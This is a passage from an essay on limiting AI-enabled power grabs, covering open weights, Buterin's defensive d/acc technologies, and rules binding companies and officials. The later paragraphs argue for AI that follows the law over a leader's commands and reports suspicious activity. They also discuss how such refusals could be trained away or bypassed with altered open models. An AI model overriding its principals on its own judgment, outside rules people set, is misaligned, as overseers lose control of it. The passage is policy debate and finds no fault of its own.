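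Any version would survive if the laboratory had already published its weights, as the Swiss institutions do with Apertus. Public ownership would add little to that protection, but public money could pay for open models that no company has a commercial reason to release.

### Spreading defences first

Vitalik Buterin wants to make the world harder to attack, so that people have less reason to concentrate power in the name of safety. Unchained quotes him objecting to the many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that this turns out well. He calls his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can mean defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential (speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones).

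His examples, which he discussed with Wiblin (2024), include air purifiers, open-source systems for detecting pathogens, and better cryptography. One cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else, so a voter could prove citizenship without giving a name. A later essay, which ChainCatcher reposted, describes a hypothetical outbreak in 2042. In this scenario, earlier outbreaks never spread because people spotted them in wastewater and public online posts, and scientists have already sequenced the new virus.

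Defences of this kind could preserve much of the benefit in the break-even example. If they limited the rise in attempts to 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.2, the risk would be 2.05% × 45%, or about 0.92%. They would also weaken Bostrom's case for surveillance, since a population that is hard to infect does not need every home laboratory to be monitored.

Many of the tools in Buterin's plan would keep working if lawful government ended. Air purifiers would still clean the air, and people who already have encryption software could keep using it. Other tools depend on organisations that officials can control, such as the city laboratories that test wastewater. None of them would stop soldiers from arresting people or give citizens a model as good as the government's, so the plan makes wide access to AI safer but doesn't replace it.

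Fitting good ventilation in schools, offices and trains would take years and a great deal of money, while open models improve every few months. That is a reason to start installing it now and to hold back the most dangerous models until that work has made progress.

### Rules for companies and officials

Independent rules could limit both companies and governments. Forethought recommends, for example, that government AI not serve partisan interests and that companies' security be strong enough to stop even their own senior executives from stealing or altering a model. Courts and inspectors can enforce such rules, but the rules would do little against a government that had stopped obeying courts.

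Davidson proposes building some of the rules into the AI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he described systems that follow the law instead of a president's or chief executive's commands, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. If a general ordered such a system to surround parliament, it could refuse without waiting for a judge to rule.

An AI's refusal to help with a coup could hold for the first days, which may be long enough. Officials who held the weights could eventually train the refusals away, but they would need time and skilled people, and someone might raise the alarm. Open weights make the refusals easier to get around, because a plotter can replace the AI with an open model already altered to obey. To prevent this, the army would have to require several commanders to approve any change to the software in its weapons.

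Training AI to refuse illegal orders helps less when a leader changes the law first. If a captured legislature voted to postpone elections indefinitely, an AI trained only to follow the law would help enforce the decision. Its developers could train it to protect elections and independent courts even against new laws, but then they would be deciding which laws a government may pass.
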